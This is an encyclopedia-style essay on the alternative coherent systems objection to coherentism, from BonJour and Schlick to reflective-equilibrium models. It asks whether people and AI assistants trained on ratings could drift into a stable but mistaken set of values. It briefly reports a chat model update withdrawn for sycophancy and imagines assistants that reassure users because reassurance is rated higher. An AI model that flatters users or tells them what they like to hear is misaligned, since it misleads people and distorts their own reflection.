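# The alternative coherent systems objection to values that humans and AI have shaped together

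## Coherence, reflection and the loop between people and AI

The alternative systems objection is an argument in the theory of knowledge against coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by belonging to a coherent system and not by resting on beliefs that need no support. It holds that coherence cannot be enough, because incompatible systems can be equally coherent. This old objection now also applies to values that people and AI shape together. People ask AI systems for personal and moral advice, and companies train AI systems on people's judgments. If each side keeps adjusting to the other, the two could settle on a stable, coherent set of values far from the one people would have reached through *unassisted reflection*, meaning reflection in which AI took no part. Such a settlement is a *jointly drifted equilibrium*. Whether it would be a mistake, and how anyone living in it could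 find out, depends on how far coherence can justify a set of beliefs.

### Where reasons stop

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* gives the example of someone who believes that tomorrow is Wednesday because today is Tuesday and Wednesday comes after Tuesday. Her reasoning supports her belief only if she has good grounds, not just a hunch, for thinking that today is Tuesday. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, a speaker predicts that Fred will die soon because Fred has cancer, but turns out to have only a hunch about the cancer. Once people learn this, nobody thinks the prediction has any support.

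So each reason seems to need a reason of its own. The series must stop at beliefs that are justified without support from other beliefs, go on forever (an option with a few defenders), or return to where it began.

Foundationalism is the view that the chain of justification ends in basic beliefs, on which all other justified beliefs depend. "I have a headache" is a good candidate for a basic belief, since nobody infers it from anything. Descartes wanted foundations that were beyond all doubt, which leaves very little to build on. Later versions let the basic beliefs be open to revision, so long as they have some support of their own.

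An obvious objection to coherentism is that it defends circular reasoning. If A is the reason for B, B is the reason for C and C is the reason for A, someone who already doubted C has learned nothing. Laurence BonJour, the American philosopher who gave coherentism one of its fullest statements in 1985, replied that justification belongs first to the whole system of beliefs, rather than passing along a line from one belief to the next. A single belief is justified by being part of that system. Coherentists often compare a system of beliefs to an arch, in which each brick both supports its neighbours and rests on them. Not everyone thinks that this answers the objection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a system's coherence still depends on beliefs that support each other.

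Coherence is the degree to which the members of a set of beliefs or values are consistent with, support and explain one another. Beliefs can be consistent without supporting one another, such as the beliefs that Joan is sitting and that two and two make four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives an example of beliefs that do support one another: John was at the scene of a robbery, he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and he deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. None of these follows logically from the others, but any two make the third more likely. BonJour's criteria for coherence start with consistency and add that a system is more coherent if it has many strong connections of this kind, and less coherent if it divides into unconnected blocks or contains anomalies it cannot explain. He gave no rule for weighing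 these criteria against one another, so comparisons of coherence are rough even on the best-known account.

All this concerns justification. Few coherentists today think that truth consists in coherence, and the objection arises because a system can be well justified without being true.

### Reflective equilibrium

Coherentism is a minority view among philosophers who work on knowledge in general, but it is widely accepted in ethics, largely because of a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Cath (2016), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes the method in stages. A person collects her moral judgments, usually about particular cases, and looks for principles that would account for them. The judgments and principles will conflict somewhere, so she goes back and forth, revising whichever side seems weaker, until neither calls for further revision.

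An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives an example of this kind of revision. Many people are sure that a hospital must not ration treatment by age, and this judgment fits their principle that age, like race, is morally irrelevant. But everyone ages, so a rule that gives old people less of some treatment need not leave any person worse off than another if the hospital applies it to everyone over a whole life. A rule that gives less to one race always will, because people don't change race. Someone who finds this convincing will amend her principle and change her mind, concluding that rationing by age might be acceptable under some conditions but rationing by race never is.

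She has reached a *narrow* reflective equilibrium by looking at cases and at principles for those cases and making them agree. Her neighbour might do the same with equal care and end up with different principles, perhaps utilitarian ones, and the narrow method gives no way to choose between them. To reach a *wide* reflective equilibrium, she must also test her view against rival moral theories, the best arguments for them, and whatever else she believes about persons and societies. In the hospital case, she would have to consider whether fairness depends on whole lives or on who needs help today, and listen to the utilitarian who counts the years of life that a treatment adds. Any of this may overturn her conclusion, and even the judgment she began with. Rawls doubted that anyone could fully reach wide equilibrium, since nobody can examine every theory, and he treated it as an ideal to approach.

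Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium starts only from *considered judgments*, which are moral judgments that a person makes with confidence and under conditions that favour good judgment. She should know the relevant facts, should not be frightened or upset, and should not stand to gain from the answer. These filters test the circumstances in which she judges, but not what she judges or how she came to be the sort of person who judges that way. According to the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, most supporters of the method don't want to filter judgments by their content, because that would decide in advance what the reflection is supposed to decide.

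Most philosophers read the method as coherentist, meaning that a principle is justified by how well it fits with everything else. Others see a modest foundationalism in it, because considered judgments have some *initial credibility* before anyone has checked how they fit. Critics have long asked where that credibility comes from. Richard Brandt, a utilitarian, argued that a person's confidence in a judgment is no evidence that the judgment deserves it, and that making a set of beliefs coherent produces only a coherent fiction if the beliefs had no initial credibility. Defenders reply that Brandt's own approach has the same problem. He wanted to base ethics on desires that have survived criticism by facts and logic, but the society that shaped people's moral judgments also shaped their desires. This reply seems fair as far as it goes, though defenders who make it also concede that everyone's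 starting points have a history.

### The loop

That history now includes AI, which is an unusual influence because developers build it partly from the human judgments it later affects. They first train a language model on a large amount of human writing. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, the developer's system scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some of the scores come from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the scoring. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. People also ask trained models for advice about their own lives. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with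 a different user, and found that in roughly 38,000 of them, or 6 per cent, users asked what they personally ought to do. Most of these questions were about matters such as health or work, but ethics was a separate category. Such conversations can change what people think, as experiments on persuasion have found, and later models learn from what those people go on to write and rate.

Several research groups have described this loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that it entrenches people's existing beliefs and may end in lock-in, where a set of beliefs or values is dominant and very hard to change. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model the loop mathematically, with a user's values and an assistant's representation of those values each influencing the other.

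Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, distinguish the loop from model collapse, the decay that sets in when developers repeatedly train models on the output of other models. Developers can counter model collapse by keeping old human text or paying for fresh human text. But fresh human text is still not independent of AI if the people who write it have already absorbed the models' views. If this is right, unassisted reflection will become harder and harder to observe, and people will have to guess where it would have led. It is less clear how far this has gone. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede that most studies so far measure whether people consult AI or would be willing to, not whether they let it settle decisions that matter.

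### Alder and Birch

About 14,500 Hyodol dolls are in use in South Korea, according to their maker. These soft AI-powered companions chat, sing and remind their owners to take their medicine, and many are for old people who live alone. Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026), an AFP story, describes Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old owner who prefers her doll to people and says that with the doll she never gets hurt. The maker uses voice recordings to train the doll's chatbot.

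An invented society, Alder, starts from about there. Its people believe that they owe frail elderly people visits from someone who cares about them. They think a daughter who lives an hour away and never visits does wrong, even if her mother has good food and a working alarm. But Alder is short of carers, so AI companions take over most of the visiting. They are good at it, remembering the names of the dead and never rushing a visit.

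The firms that build the companions also run the assistants everyone else uses, and they train both on users' ratings. Over the years, more of those users have grown up with a companion in their grandmother's flat. When they ask an assistant whether they should give up a Sunday to visit her, it sometimes tells them to go and sometimes tells them that she has company and they need not feel guilty. Users rate the reassuring answers slightly higher, so the next assistant reassures people slightly more often. The idea then seems a little more obvious to the people who hear it, and their ratings train the assistant after that.

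Thirty years on, people and AI in Alder agree that human visits are a pastime and not a duty, and they justify this with a shared theory of dignity. They hold that dignity is freedom from depending on anybody's goodwill. In their view, a visitor who comes out of duty makes the old person a burden and lets her know it, while a companion resents nothing, so its care leaves her dignity intact. People who enjoy her company should still visit, as they might to play chess. The theory covers other cases too, implying that it is wrong to leave an old man without a companion or to shame his grandson into visiting him. It also accounts for the old belief in a duty to visit, since Alder's grandparents had no machines to do the work and needed a sense of duty to get it done.

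Birch starts with the same belief, shortage of carers, companions and training method as Alder, and differs only in the ratings from the first few months. By chance, a few more of Birch's early raters had sat with a dying parent, and they rated the reassuring answers lower. For example, 48 in 100 early raters might have preferred reassurance in Birch, compared with 52 in Alder. The story assumes that such a small gap could make the two societies very different, but whether it could depends on how the loop behaves.

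After thirty years, people and AI in Birch agree that leaving care to machines is wrong. They also have a theory that dignity lies in mattering to someone who could have been elsewhere. They reason that a machine companion has nowhere else to be, so its attention, however pleasant, cannot give an old person what she is owed. Machines may lift and wash her, but they may not replace her visitors. The theory explains why a fond neighbour counts as a visitor and a bored official does not. Birch can also explain Alder as a place where people came to believe what was convenient.

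There is little difference between the two systems by BonJour's criteria. Each is consistent and closely connected, and each accounts for the facts that might seem to count against it, including the other's existence. Wider reflection does not obviously favor either one. Assistants in Alder will set out Birch's best arguments for anyone who asks, and people listen and remain unconvinced. Rawls's filters would exclude the judgment of a granddaughter who wants her Sunday free, since she stands to gain, but not that of a man of fifty with no living elders, who in Alder agrees with her. Both settlements are stable because anyone with doubts discusses them with friends and an assistant, who all lead her back to the view she started with.

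Nothing in the story shows that Alder is the society that went wrong. Its people will point out that the duty to visit used to fall mostly on daughters, and Bang Chun-ja presumably knows who has hurt her. We also don't know what either society would have concluded by reflecting without AI. If both would have reached the same conclusion, at least one is now far from it, but we can't tell which, or whether that is bad. Alder's people believe they freed themselves from a false obligation, while Birch's people believe they learned to recognise a wrong that their grandparents never had the chance to commit. If both call this moral progress, what, if anything, makes one of them right?

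## Why coherence alone cannot pick out one system of beliefs

The people of Alder can show that their beliefs about visiting the old fit together well, and so can the people of Birch. Neither society can refute the other this way. Philosophers met the same difficulty long before anyone trained a machine on human judgments, and they put it in a general form that has nothing to do with ethics:

1. Coherence is sufficient for justification. If a person's system of beliefs is coherent enough, her beliefs are justified.
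2. For any coherent system of beliefs, there are other systems that are equally coherent and incompatible with it.
3. So the beliefs in all these incompatible systems would be equally justified, if people held them.
4. At most one of the systems can be wholly true, so coherence is no sign of truth.

A coherentist could accept all this and reply that justification has nothing to do with truth. Hardly anyone wants to say this, since justified beliefs are supposed to be more likely to be true, and saying it would not help much. Some philosophers think that a person could have justified beliefs even if a machine had fed her false experiences all her life. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even these philosophers face a problem, because someone who knows that her system has many equally coherent rivals seems to have no good reason to hold it just because it is coherent.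 Critics therefore treat the argument as a reason to give up the claim that coherence is sufficient for justification.

The last step needs another premise, though. Suppose the police have ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is guilty, and eight have alibis. The alibis don't show which of the other two is guilty, but each of those two is now five times as likely to be guilty as before. Similarly, if coherence ruled out almost every false system and left only two candidates, it would be a very good sign of truth, even though it could not show which of the two was true. Coherence is worthless as a sign of truth only if a great many false systems are coherent. So the argument depends on how many coherent rivals there are, and the philosophers who first used it made quite different claims about that.

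### Hanged bishops and fairy tales

The argument began as an attack on a theory of truth. Early in the twentieth century, the English idealist Harold Joachim held that a judgment is true insofar as it belongs to one complete and coherent system. Bertrand Russell replied with the sentence "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder". William Stubbs, a Bishop of Oxford, died in his bed in 1901, but it is easy to invent a victim, a motive and a hangman that make the sentence part of a coherent story. In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell (1959) recalled concluding that Joachim's criterion could not distinguish right judgments from wrong ones in the ordinary sense.

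The Philosophers' Magazine defends more cautious versions of the theory. On its account, the hanging could enter someone's beliefs only as a fantasy, so it could never be part of a properly coherent system. But this excludes the story because of where it came from, not because it fails to fit with the other beliefs.

Russell made the point more generally in *Truth and Falsehood*, a chapter published in 1912. A novelist with enough imagination might invent a past that fits everything people now know but is nothing like the real one. Scientists often have two hypotheses that both account for all the known facts. They look for a new fact that would rule one out, but nothing guarantees that they will find it. Russell claimed only that nobody had proved that there is just one coherent system. He still thought coherence was an important test of truth once some truths are known.

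*The Foundation of Knowledge* (Schlick, 1934) argues against Otto Neurath, who belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists led by Moritz Schlick. Neurath thought that scientists may revise even reports of observations to make them fit with everything else. Schlick answered that a fairy tale would then be as true as a chemistry textbook, provided that it never contradicts itself. The storyteller could set the tale on a distant star, where nobody can check it, but he doesn't need to. If fit is all that matters, he can just as well demand that everyone else revise their statements to fit his.

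Schlick also described how to produce the rivals. Someone with a set of conflicting statements can drop a few to make the rest consistent, then go back and drop different ones. For example, one person reports that a train left at nine, another that the journey took one hour and a third that the train arrived at eleven. Any two of these reports can be true together, but not all three. Dropping each in turn gives three consistent stories, in which the train left at ten, took two hours or arrived at ten. Ten unrelated conflicts like this one would give 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, consistent stories.

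Schlick used "coherence" to mean only the absence of contradiction, which is much less than BonJour later required. If a coherent system must also explain things, some of these stories will be ruled out. A story in which a train takes two hours instead of its usual one must give a reason for the delay, but it is easy to invent a signal failure. Schlick concluded that some statements must stay fixed while the rest adapt to them, and that statements qualify for this role by coming from observation.

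The objection outlived the coherence theory of truth because philosophers still used coherence as a test of truth. Brand Blanshard, an American idealist, argued in 1939 that accepting the test means accepting the theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* reconstructs his argument, if truth were a matter of matching the facts, a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might still fail to match them, so coherence could not be a test of truth. Blanshard was sure that coherence is the test, so he concluded that truth must be coherence. Later coherentists mostly kept the test but rejected his conclusion. They think that truth is a matter of matching the facts, or take the notion of truth for granted, so they have to explain why coherent beliefs should be likely to be true.

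The objection is in one respect less damaging to a coherence theory of justification than to a coherence theory of truth. If coherence made beliefs true, incompatible coherent systems would all be true, which is absurd. Incompatible beliefs can all be justified, however, since two detectives with different clues may reasonably suspect different people. But the detectives have clues to support their suspicions, and the objection to a coherence theory of justification is that incompatible systems would be equally justified just because of how their parts fit together, whatever the facts were.

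### Isolation and circular reasoning

Critics often also raise the isolation objection, that a coherent system may have no contact with the world. Coherence is a relation among beliefs, and seeing or hearing something is not in itself a belief, so a person's beliefs could cohere perfectly whatever she saw or heard. This would be a problem even if there were only one coherent system, because that system might describe nothing real. Contact with the world would not necessarily rule out rival systems. Russell's scientists make observations all the time and can still have two hypotheses that fit them all. To answer the alternative systems objection, the contact has to favour one system over another.

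Kvanvig separates the two objections in a similar way in *Coherentism and Justified Inconsistent Beliefs*. He treats isolation as a problem about the role of experience, and the existence of rival coherent systems as a problem about how justification relates to truth. He thinks neither objection defeats coherentism.

The charge of circular reasoning is about how beliefs support each other, and it would apply even if nobody had thought of an alternative system. BonJour's appeal to the whole system may answer that charge, but it doesn't rule out the alternatives, because they are whole systems too.

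### Systems that somebody holds

An obvious reply to Schlick is that nobody believes his fairy tales. Some logical positivists, members of the movement that grew up around the Vienna Circle, used a reply of this kind to defend a coherence theory of truth. According to the encyclopedia article *Coherence Theory of Truth*, they held that true statements must cohere with the system that the scientists of their own culture accept. Schlick answered that people trust what scientists agree on because they know how scientists arrive at such statements, and that a majority that formed its opinions in some other way would not deserve the same trust.

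In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), BonJour defended a coherence theory of justification by requiring that somebody actually hold the system of beliefs, and that it stay coherent over the long run while its holder keeps using it and adding to it. This excludes systems that are merely made up, but people hold incompatible systems, and some of those have lasted for centuries.

So BonJour added what he called the Observation Requirement, that a system must include the belief that a reasonable variety of *cognitively spontaneous* beliefs are likely to be true. A belief is cognitively spontaneous if it comes to a person without inference or choice, as when she looks up and finds herself believing that there is a red book on the desk. Suppose that somebody sincerely adopts the story of the hanged bishop, then opens an old newspaper and finds herself believing that it reports his peaceful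 death. By the standards of her own system, beliefs about what is printed in front of her are usually true. She must either give up her belief in the hanging or decide that the newspaper is wrong, and then that the parish register is wrong too. BonJour expected a false system to face such conflicts repeatedly. He argued that if a system has taken in spontaneous beliefs for a long time and is still coherent and stable, it is probably close to the truth.

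Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, quotes BonJour's conclusion that two systems, or possibly more, might still pass, but no longer indefinitely many, and that other theories of knowledge might face the same tie. If he was right, this was a large gain, because ruling out most of the candidates is progress even when more than one remains. Robert Fogelin, who defended a form of ancient scepticism, was not satisfied with the appeal to other theories. He pointed out that if every theory of justification has the problem, perhaps the sceptic is right about all of them.

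The requirement has a weakness on either of two readings. It may only demand that a system include the *belief* that spontaneous beliefs occur and are mostly true, in which case a storyteller can write that belief into the story, along with some imaginary observations to support it. If the spontaneous beliefs really have to occur, then something besides coherence is helping to pick out the system.

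BonJour (1997), in *Haack on Justification and Experience*, conceded that the alternative systems objection "recurs all over again", since any number of systems could describe themselves as meeting the requirement. His earlier answer had been that somebody must actually believe the system. But to use this answer, a person has to know which beliefs she has and which of them came to her spontaneously, and a coherentist cannot take that awareness for granted. BonJour gave up coherentism for foundationalism, and two years later he called coherentism "pretty obviously untenable, indeed hopeless" (quoted in Norton 2020, *Coherentism and the Material Theory of Induction*). In 1997, though, he still expected the correct theory to give coherence a major part.

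Van Cleve's *Why Coherence Is not Enough* describes one other way out. Perhaps it is enough that a person's spontaneous beliefs occur, even if she does not know that they do. This is a form of externalism, the view that facts a person is unaware of can help to give her knowledge. It avoids foundationalism but makes her knowledge depend on more than the coherence of her beliefs.

### Something in their favour

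C. I. Lewis, an American philosopher whose work started much of this debate, never thought that coherence was enough. In 1946 he defined a *congruent* set of statements as one in which each statement is more probable given the others than it is on its own. In van Cleve's example, someone seems to remember seeing a skunk last night, smelling one, and leaving the lid on the garbage can, and now sees the can knocked over and trash everywhere. Together, these make it very likely that a skunk was there. But Lewis insisted that each memory must have a little credibility to begin with, simply because the person remembers it. Without that, he thought, the memories could fit together in every detail, like the episodes of a novel, and be no more likely to be true.

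Nicholas Rescher's 1973 theory starts from *truth-candidates*, which are claims with something in their favour and which often conflict. Rescher lists every consistent selection of candidates that would become inconsistent if any other candidate were added, then accepts the most plausible selection. The three reports about the train give three such selections, each containing two reports. If the departure and arrival times come from the station clock, and the length of the journey from a sleepy passenger, the most plausible selection is the two clock times, which imply that the train took two hours. Consistency only narrows the options to three, so Rescher needs plausibility to choose among them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no obvious connection between what he means by plausibility and coherence in the usual sense.

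Lewis and Rescher can both explain what is wrong with Schlick's fairy tale. It has no initial credibility for its coherence to increase.

### Two witnesses

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.10, before anyone testifies. Two witnesses each affirm it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, and neither influences the other. Both will affirm it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if it is true and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if it is false. So the probability that the claim is true and both affirm it is 0.10 × 0.36 = 0.036, and the probability that it is false and both affirm it is 0.90 × 0.16 = 0.144. Once both have affirmed it, its probability is 0.036 ÷ (0.036 + 0.144) = 0.20, twice the prior.

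One witness alone would have raised the probability to about 0.14. If the second witness merely copies the first, his agreement was certain once the first had spoken, so the probability stays at about 0.14. If each witness affirms the claim half the time whether or not it is true, the probability stays at 0.10.

| The witnesses | Both affirm if true | Both affirm if false | Probability afterwards |
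|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Second copies half the time | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Second always copies | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Independent, no better than chance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

In every row the witnesses agree completely, so their reports are equally coherent. The final probability depends on how reliable they are and whether they copied one another. Independent witnesses who are only slightly better than chance can make a claim very probable if there are enough of them. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, so six would raise the probability above 0.5 and twelve would raise it to about 0.94. But a thousand witnesses who are no better than chance would leave it at 0.10. In general, if independent reports don't raise a claim's probability individually, they don't raise it together. Michael Huemer argued for this result in 1997, and Erik Olsson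 gave a more general proof in 2002.

In 1985, BonJour thought that agreement among independent witnesses could show that they were telling the truth even if they were known to be habitual liars, so they needed no initial credibility. Van Cleve uses a formula of Huemer's to show that this is half right. The witnesses can be wrong most of the time, but they must do better than chance. Suppose two people independently report the last digit of a license plate, and each is right only 30 per cent of the time. The probability that both are right is 0.09. The probability that both give the same wrong digit is 0.7 × 0.7 ÷ 9, or about 0.054. So if they agree, the probability that they are right is about 0.62. If each were right only 10 per cent of the time, as they would be if they guessed at random, their agreement would be no evidence that they were right.

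It is easy to give witnesses credibility by accident. Imagine ten equally likely suspects, one of them called Smith, and a witness who is equally likely to be a perfect truth-teller or a perfect liar. The witness is nine times as likely to name Smith if Smith is guilty as if Smith is innocent, because a liar has nine wrong names to choose from and will pick an innocent Smith only one time in nine. So although the witness may seem to have no credibility, a single accusation raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.10 to 0.50, and a second independent accusation raises it to 0.90. Olsson takes this to show that BonJour was relying on the initial credibility he claimed to do without. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, reads BonJour more charitably, taking a report without credibility to be one that leaves the claim no more likely than not, even if it raises the claim's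 probability a good deal.

### Is this still coherentism?

A coherentist who accepts initial credibility looks very much like a foundationalist. BonJour defined weak foundationalism as the view that basic beliefs have some justification of their own, but too little for knowledge, and that coherence can increase it. Lewis's view fits this definition. Rescher rejected the label because he saw nothing foundational about admitting that people need inputs to learn about the world. But his reason doesn't separate him from weak foundationalists, who also treat their basic beliefs as inputs and are just as willing to discard them.

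Roche has a better defence, which distinguishes credibility from justification. In a case he adapts from BonJour, a man called Norman has reliable clairvoyance but knows nothing about it. He finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. Norman's believing this makes it much more likely to be true, so his belief has initial credibility in the sense of the witness calculation. But he has no reason for the belief, so a coherentist can call it unjustified. On this view, only other beliefs can be reasons, and all justification still comes from beliefs supporting each other. Credibility is a fact about how well a person's beliefs track the truth, and Roche sees no reason for coherentists to deny that it exists.

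Roche also asks when coherence should be expected to lead to truth. He thinks it would be unfair to require this when a person's ways of forming beliefs are more likely to be bad than good, because other theories that allow justified beliefs to be false would also have trouble meeting that standard. He prefers to test coherence under ignorance, where good and bad ways of forming beliefs are equally likely. As the accusations against Smith show, that starting point already gives each belief some credibility.

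This seems to save a form of coherentism, since coherence could still be what justifies beliefs. But it does not provide a way to choose between rival systems by their coherence. If Roche is right, two people with equally coherent systems could be equally justified even though one was far more likely to be right, because they formed their beliefs in different ways. Lewis would say that one of them has better starting points. Roche and Lewis disagree about what to call the difference, but both attribute it to something other than coherence.

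Huemer later withdrew his own refutation and, in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, suggested another way to define a report with no initial credibility. Such a report doesn't change the probability of a claim if the other witness fails to support it. Agreement can then raise the probability even though an unsupported report cannot. The mathematics works, but the first report still has some initial credibility. It must raise the probability a little before anyone hears from the second witness, because the second witness may confirm it. Huemer still doesn't find coherentism plausible, but he thinks this argument fails to refute it.

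### When the more coherent story is less likely

Even if all the witnesses are independent and somewhat credible, the more coherent of two stories may not be the more probable one, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence can guarantee that it is, and Olsson proved a similar result in 2005. In these proofs, a measure of coherence is any formula that uses only the probabilities of the claims themselves. One such formula divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Another, from Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that all are true by what that probability would be if the claims were statistically independent.

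Bovens and Hartmann's proof relies on pairs of stories in which the more probable story becomes the less probable one when the witnesses are more reliable. Suppose one story is about a robbery in Kent and another is about a robbery in Leeds. Each consists of three claims from three witnesses, and each has a prior probability of 0.10 of being entirely true. If the Kent story is not entirely true, exactly two of its claims are false. For the Leeds story, there is a probability of 0.30 that exactly one claim is false and 0.60 that all three are. If the witnesses affirm true claims with probability 0.6 and false ones with probability 0.4, their testimony makes the Leeds story slightly more probable than the Kent story, at 0.21 to 0.20. With better witnesses, whose figures are 0.8 and 0.2, the Kent story is more probable, at 0.64 to 0.54. Good witnesses rarely make one mistake, and two or three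 even more rarely, so the chance of a single false claim keeps the Leeds story's probability lower. Any measure of coherence must rank the two stories without taking the witnesses' reliability into account, so whichever story it ranks higher, there are witnesses who make the other one more probable.

Olsson's argument needs only two witnesses who affirm the same claim. For such a pair, Shogenji's measure is 1 divided by the prior probability of the claim, so agreement on something unlikely counts as more coherent. This is a sensible measure of how striking the agreement is, but the more coherent testimony can leave its claim less probable. If the original two witnesses agree on a claim with a prior of 0.10, the measure is 10 and the claim's probability rises to 0.20. If they agree on a claim with a prior of 0.50, the measure is only 2, but the probability rises to about 0.69. Olsson showed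 that any measure will go wrong for some level of reliability unless it gives every such case the same score, in which case it cannot distinguish between them.

Some philosophers accept these results and defend coherence as a rule of thumb. Staffan Angere ran computer simulations and found that, on almost all the established measures, the more coherent set of claims is usually the more probable one. Olsson concedes that *incoherence* is often a good reason to reconsider. Norton doubts that the results show much about coherence, because he thinks philosophers turned it into a probabilistic notion before they had clearly explained what it was.

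Huemer questions what it means for other things to be equal. If the three claims in each story are equally likely, each claim has a prior of 0.40 in the Kent story and 0.30 in the Leeds story, so the comparison is not quite fair. He points out that the proofs no longer work if these priors must also be equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as probably the most promising approach for coherentists, but adds that if they keep adding conditions, coherence will eventually lead to truth by definition.

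Huemer also doubts that coherence depends only on what the witnesses say. If one witness says the same thing twice, the content is the same as when two witnesses say it independently, but the repetition shouldn't make anyone more convinced. He suggests that coherentists could refuse to count such repetition as the kind of coherence that justifies. But then nobody could tell how much of that kind of coherence a system had without finding out how its parts came to agree. The people of Alder and their assistants agree about dignity, but they didn't reach that agreement independently. Firms trained the assistants on what people in Alder liked to hear, and many of those people learned what to think from an assistant.

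## How many stable results moral reflection can have

If people reflecting carefully without machines could reach either Alder's theory of dignity or Birch's, AI only moved each society towards a result it could have reached anyway. If careful reflection leads to just one result, at least one of the two societies has missed it. So it matters whether coherent systems of *values* have equally coherent rivals even without AI. Schlick's rival stories only had to avoid contradiction. Reflective equilibrium requires much more, and might leave a person with only one stable result.

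Rawls raised the question of whether there is only one reflective equilibrium but declined to speculate. Two early reviewers, R. M. Hare and Peter Singer, argued that people who start from different judgments can reach different equilibria. Hare thought this made the method subjectivist, while Singer thought it made the method relativist. Brandt complained that the method seemed to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices".

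In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave this no-convergence objection its best-known modern form. They asked whether one person could reach only one equilibrium from her starting point, and whether different people would all reach the same one. If one person could reach either of two equilibria, two people who share her starting point could reach different ones, so people can be sure of agreeing only if each has a single equilibrium. Kelly and McGrath granted for the sake of argument that each person does, but argued that people start from different judgments and so may still disagree after following the method perfectly. One might well expect a good method to bring such people together over time. They concluded that equilibrium is too weak to justify moral beliefs by itself, and that people should start only from judgments they are already justified in holding.

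Other critics doubt even that each person has a single equilibrium. Daniel Bonevac pointed out that people can't deal with all their conflicting judgments at once, and that the order in which they take them may affect where they end up. This is *path dependence*, which means that the end state depends on the starting point or the order of steps.

Defenders don't deny that results can differ. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, think disagreement is harmless when it arises because people want different things from a theory or bring different background theories to it. They also think critics exaggerate how far the result depends on the initial judgments, since the search for good principles gives people strong reasons to revise those judgments. For a long time neither side could test such claims, because nobody had described the method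 precisely enough.

### A model of one person's reflection

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a computer model of the method. It represents a topic as a list of sentences, their negations, and the arguments that connect them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may conflict in less obvious ways. Her *theory* is a set of principles from the same list. It must be fully consistent, and its content is everything that follows from it.

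A small example, based on an article by the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, has four sentences:

1. A judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
2. A bystander may switch a runaway trolley to another track, so that it kills one workman instead of five.
3. A bystander must not push a fat man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save the five.
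4. A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone.

Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3 and the negation of sentence 2. Someone who starts by accepting sentences 1, 2 and 3 has consistent commitments but no theory to explain why the switch is different from the bridge.

The model gives her position three scores, each with a maximum of 1. *Account* measures how well her theory matches her commitments. She loses most for commitments that her theory contradicts or does not imply, and a little for implications that she has not accepted. *Systematicity* is higher when fewer principles imply more sentences. *Faithfulness* measures how many of her initial commitments she has kept, and she can add new ones without penalty. The overall score is a weighted sum:

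overall score = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness

The weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to 1 and represent how much she cares about each goal when they conflict.

She then adopts the theory that gives the best overall score with her current commitments, then the commitments that give the best score with that theory, and repeats these two steps until neither her theory nor her commitments change. This process always ends, because there are only finitely many positions and no step lowers the score. She is in *full* equilibrium if no other position has a higher overall score and if her theory implies all her commitments and nothing else.

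With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, she adopts sentence 4 as her theory. It contradicts her judgment about the switch, but it is a single principle that covers all the cases. She then accepts sentence 4 as a commitment and changes her mind about the switch. Thomson, who had long defended the bystander, also changed her mind about it in 2008.

She could have kept her three judgments and made each a principle. Together they imply that sentence 4 is false, so this theory has three principles and its content is four sentences. The table compares the two positions under two sets of weights.

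| Final position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Overall score, weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Overall score, weights 0.55, 0.05, 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 4 is the only principle, and she now condemns using the switch | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.975 |
| Her three initial judgments are the principles, and she rejects sentence 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The scores fall with the square of the shortfall. Reversing one commitment in a topic of four sentences lowers faithfulness by (1/4)², or about 0.06. Using two principles more than the minimum in a theory with a content of four sentences lowers systematicity by (2/4)², or 0.25. The theory matches the commitments perfectly in both positions, so which position scores higher depends on how much weight a person gives to faithfulness and to systematicity. A person who cares mostly about having a simple theory will condemn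 the bystander for using the switch, while one who cares more about her initial judgments will permit him to use it.

Beisbart and colleagues conclude that the old dispute about whether the method is too conservative was premature, because the answer depends on the weights. They leave open whether the method requires certain weights, whether the weights depend on the topic, or whether people may choose their own. If people may choose, two careful people could start out agreeing about every case and every argument and still reach opposite verdicts about the switch.

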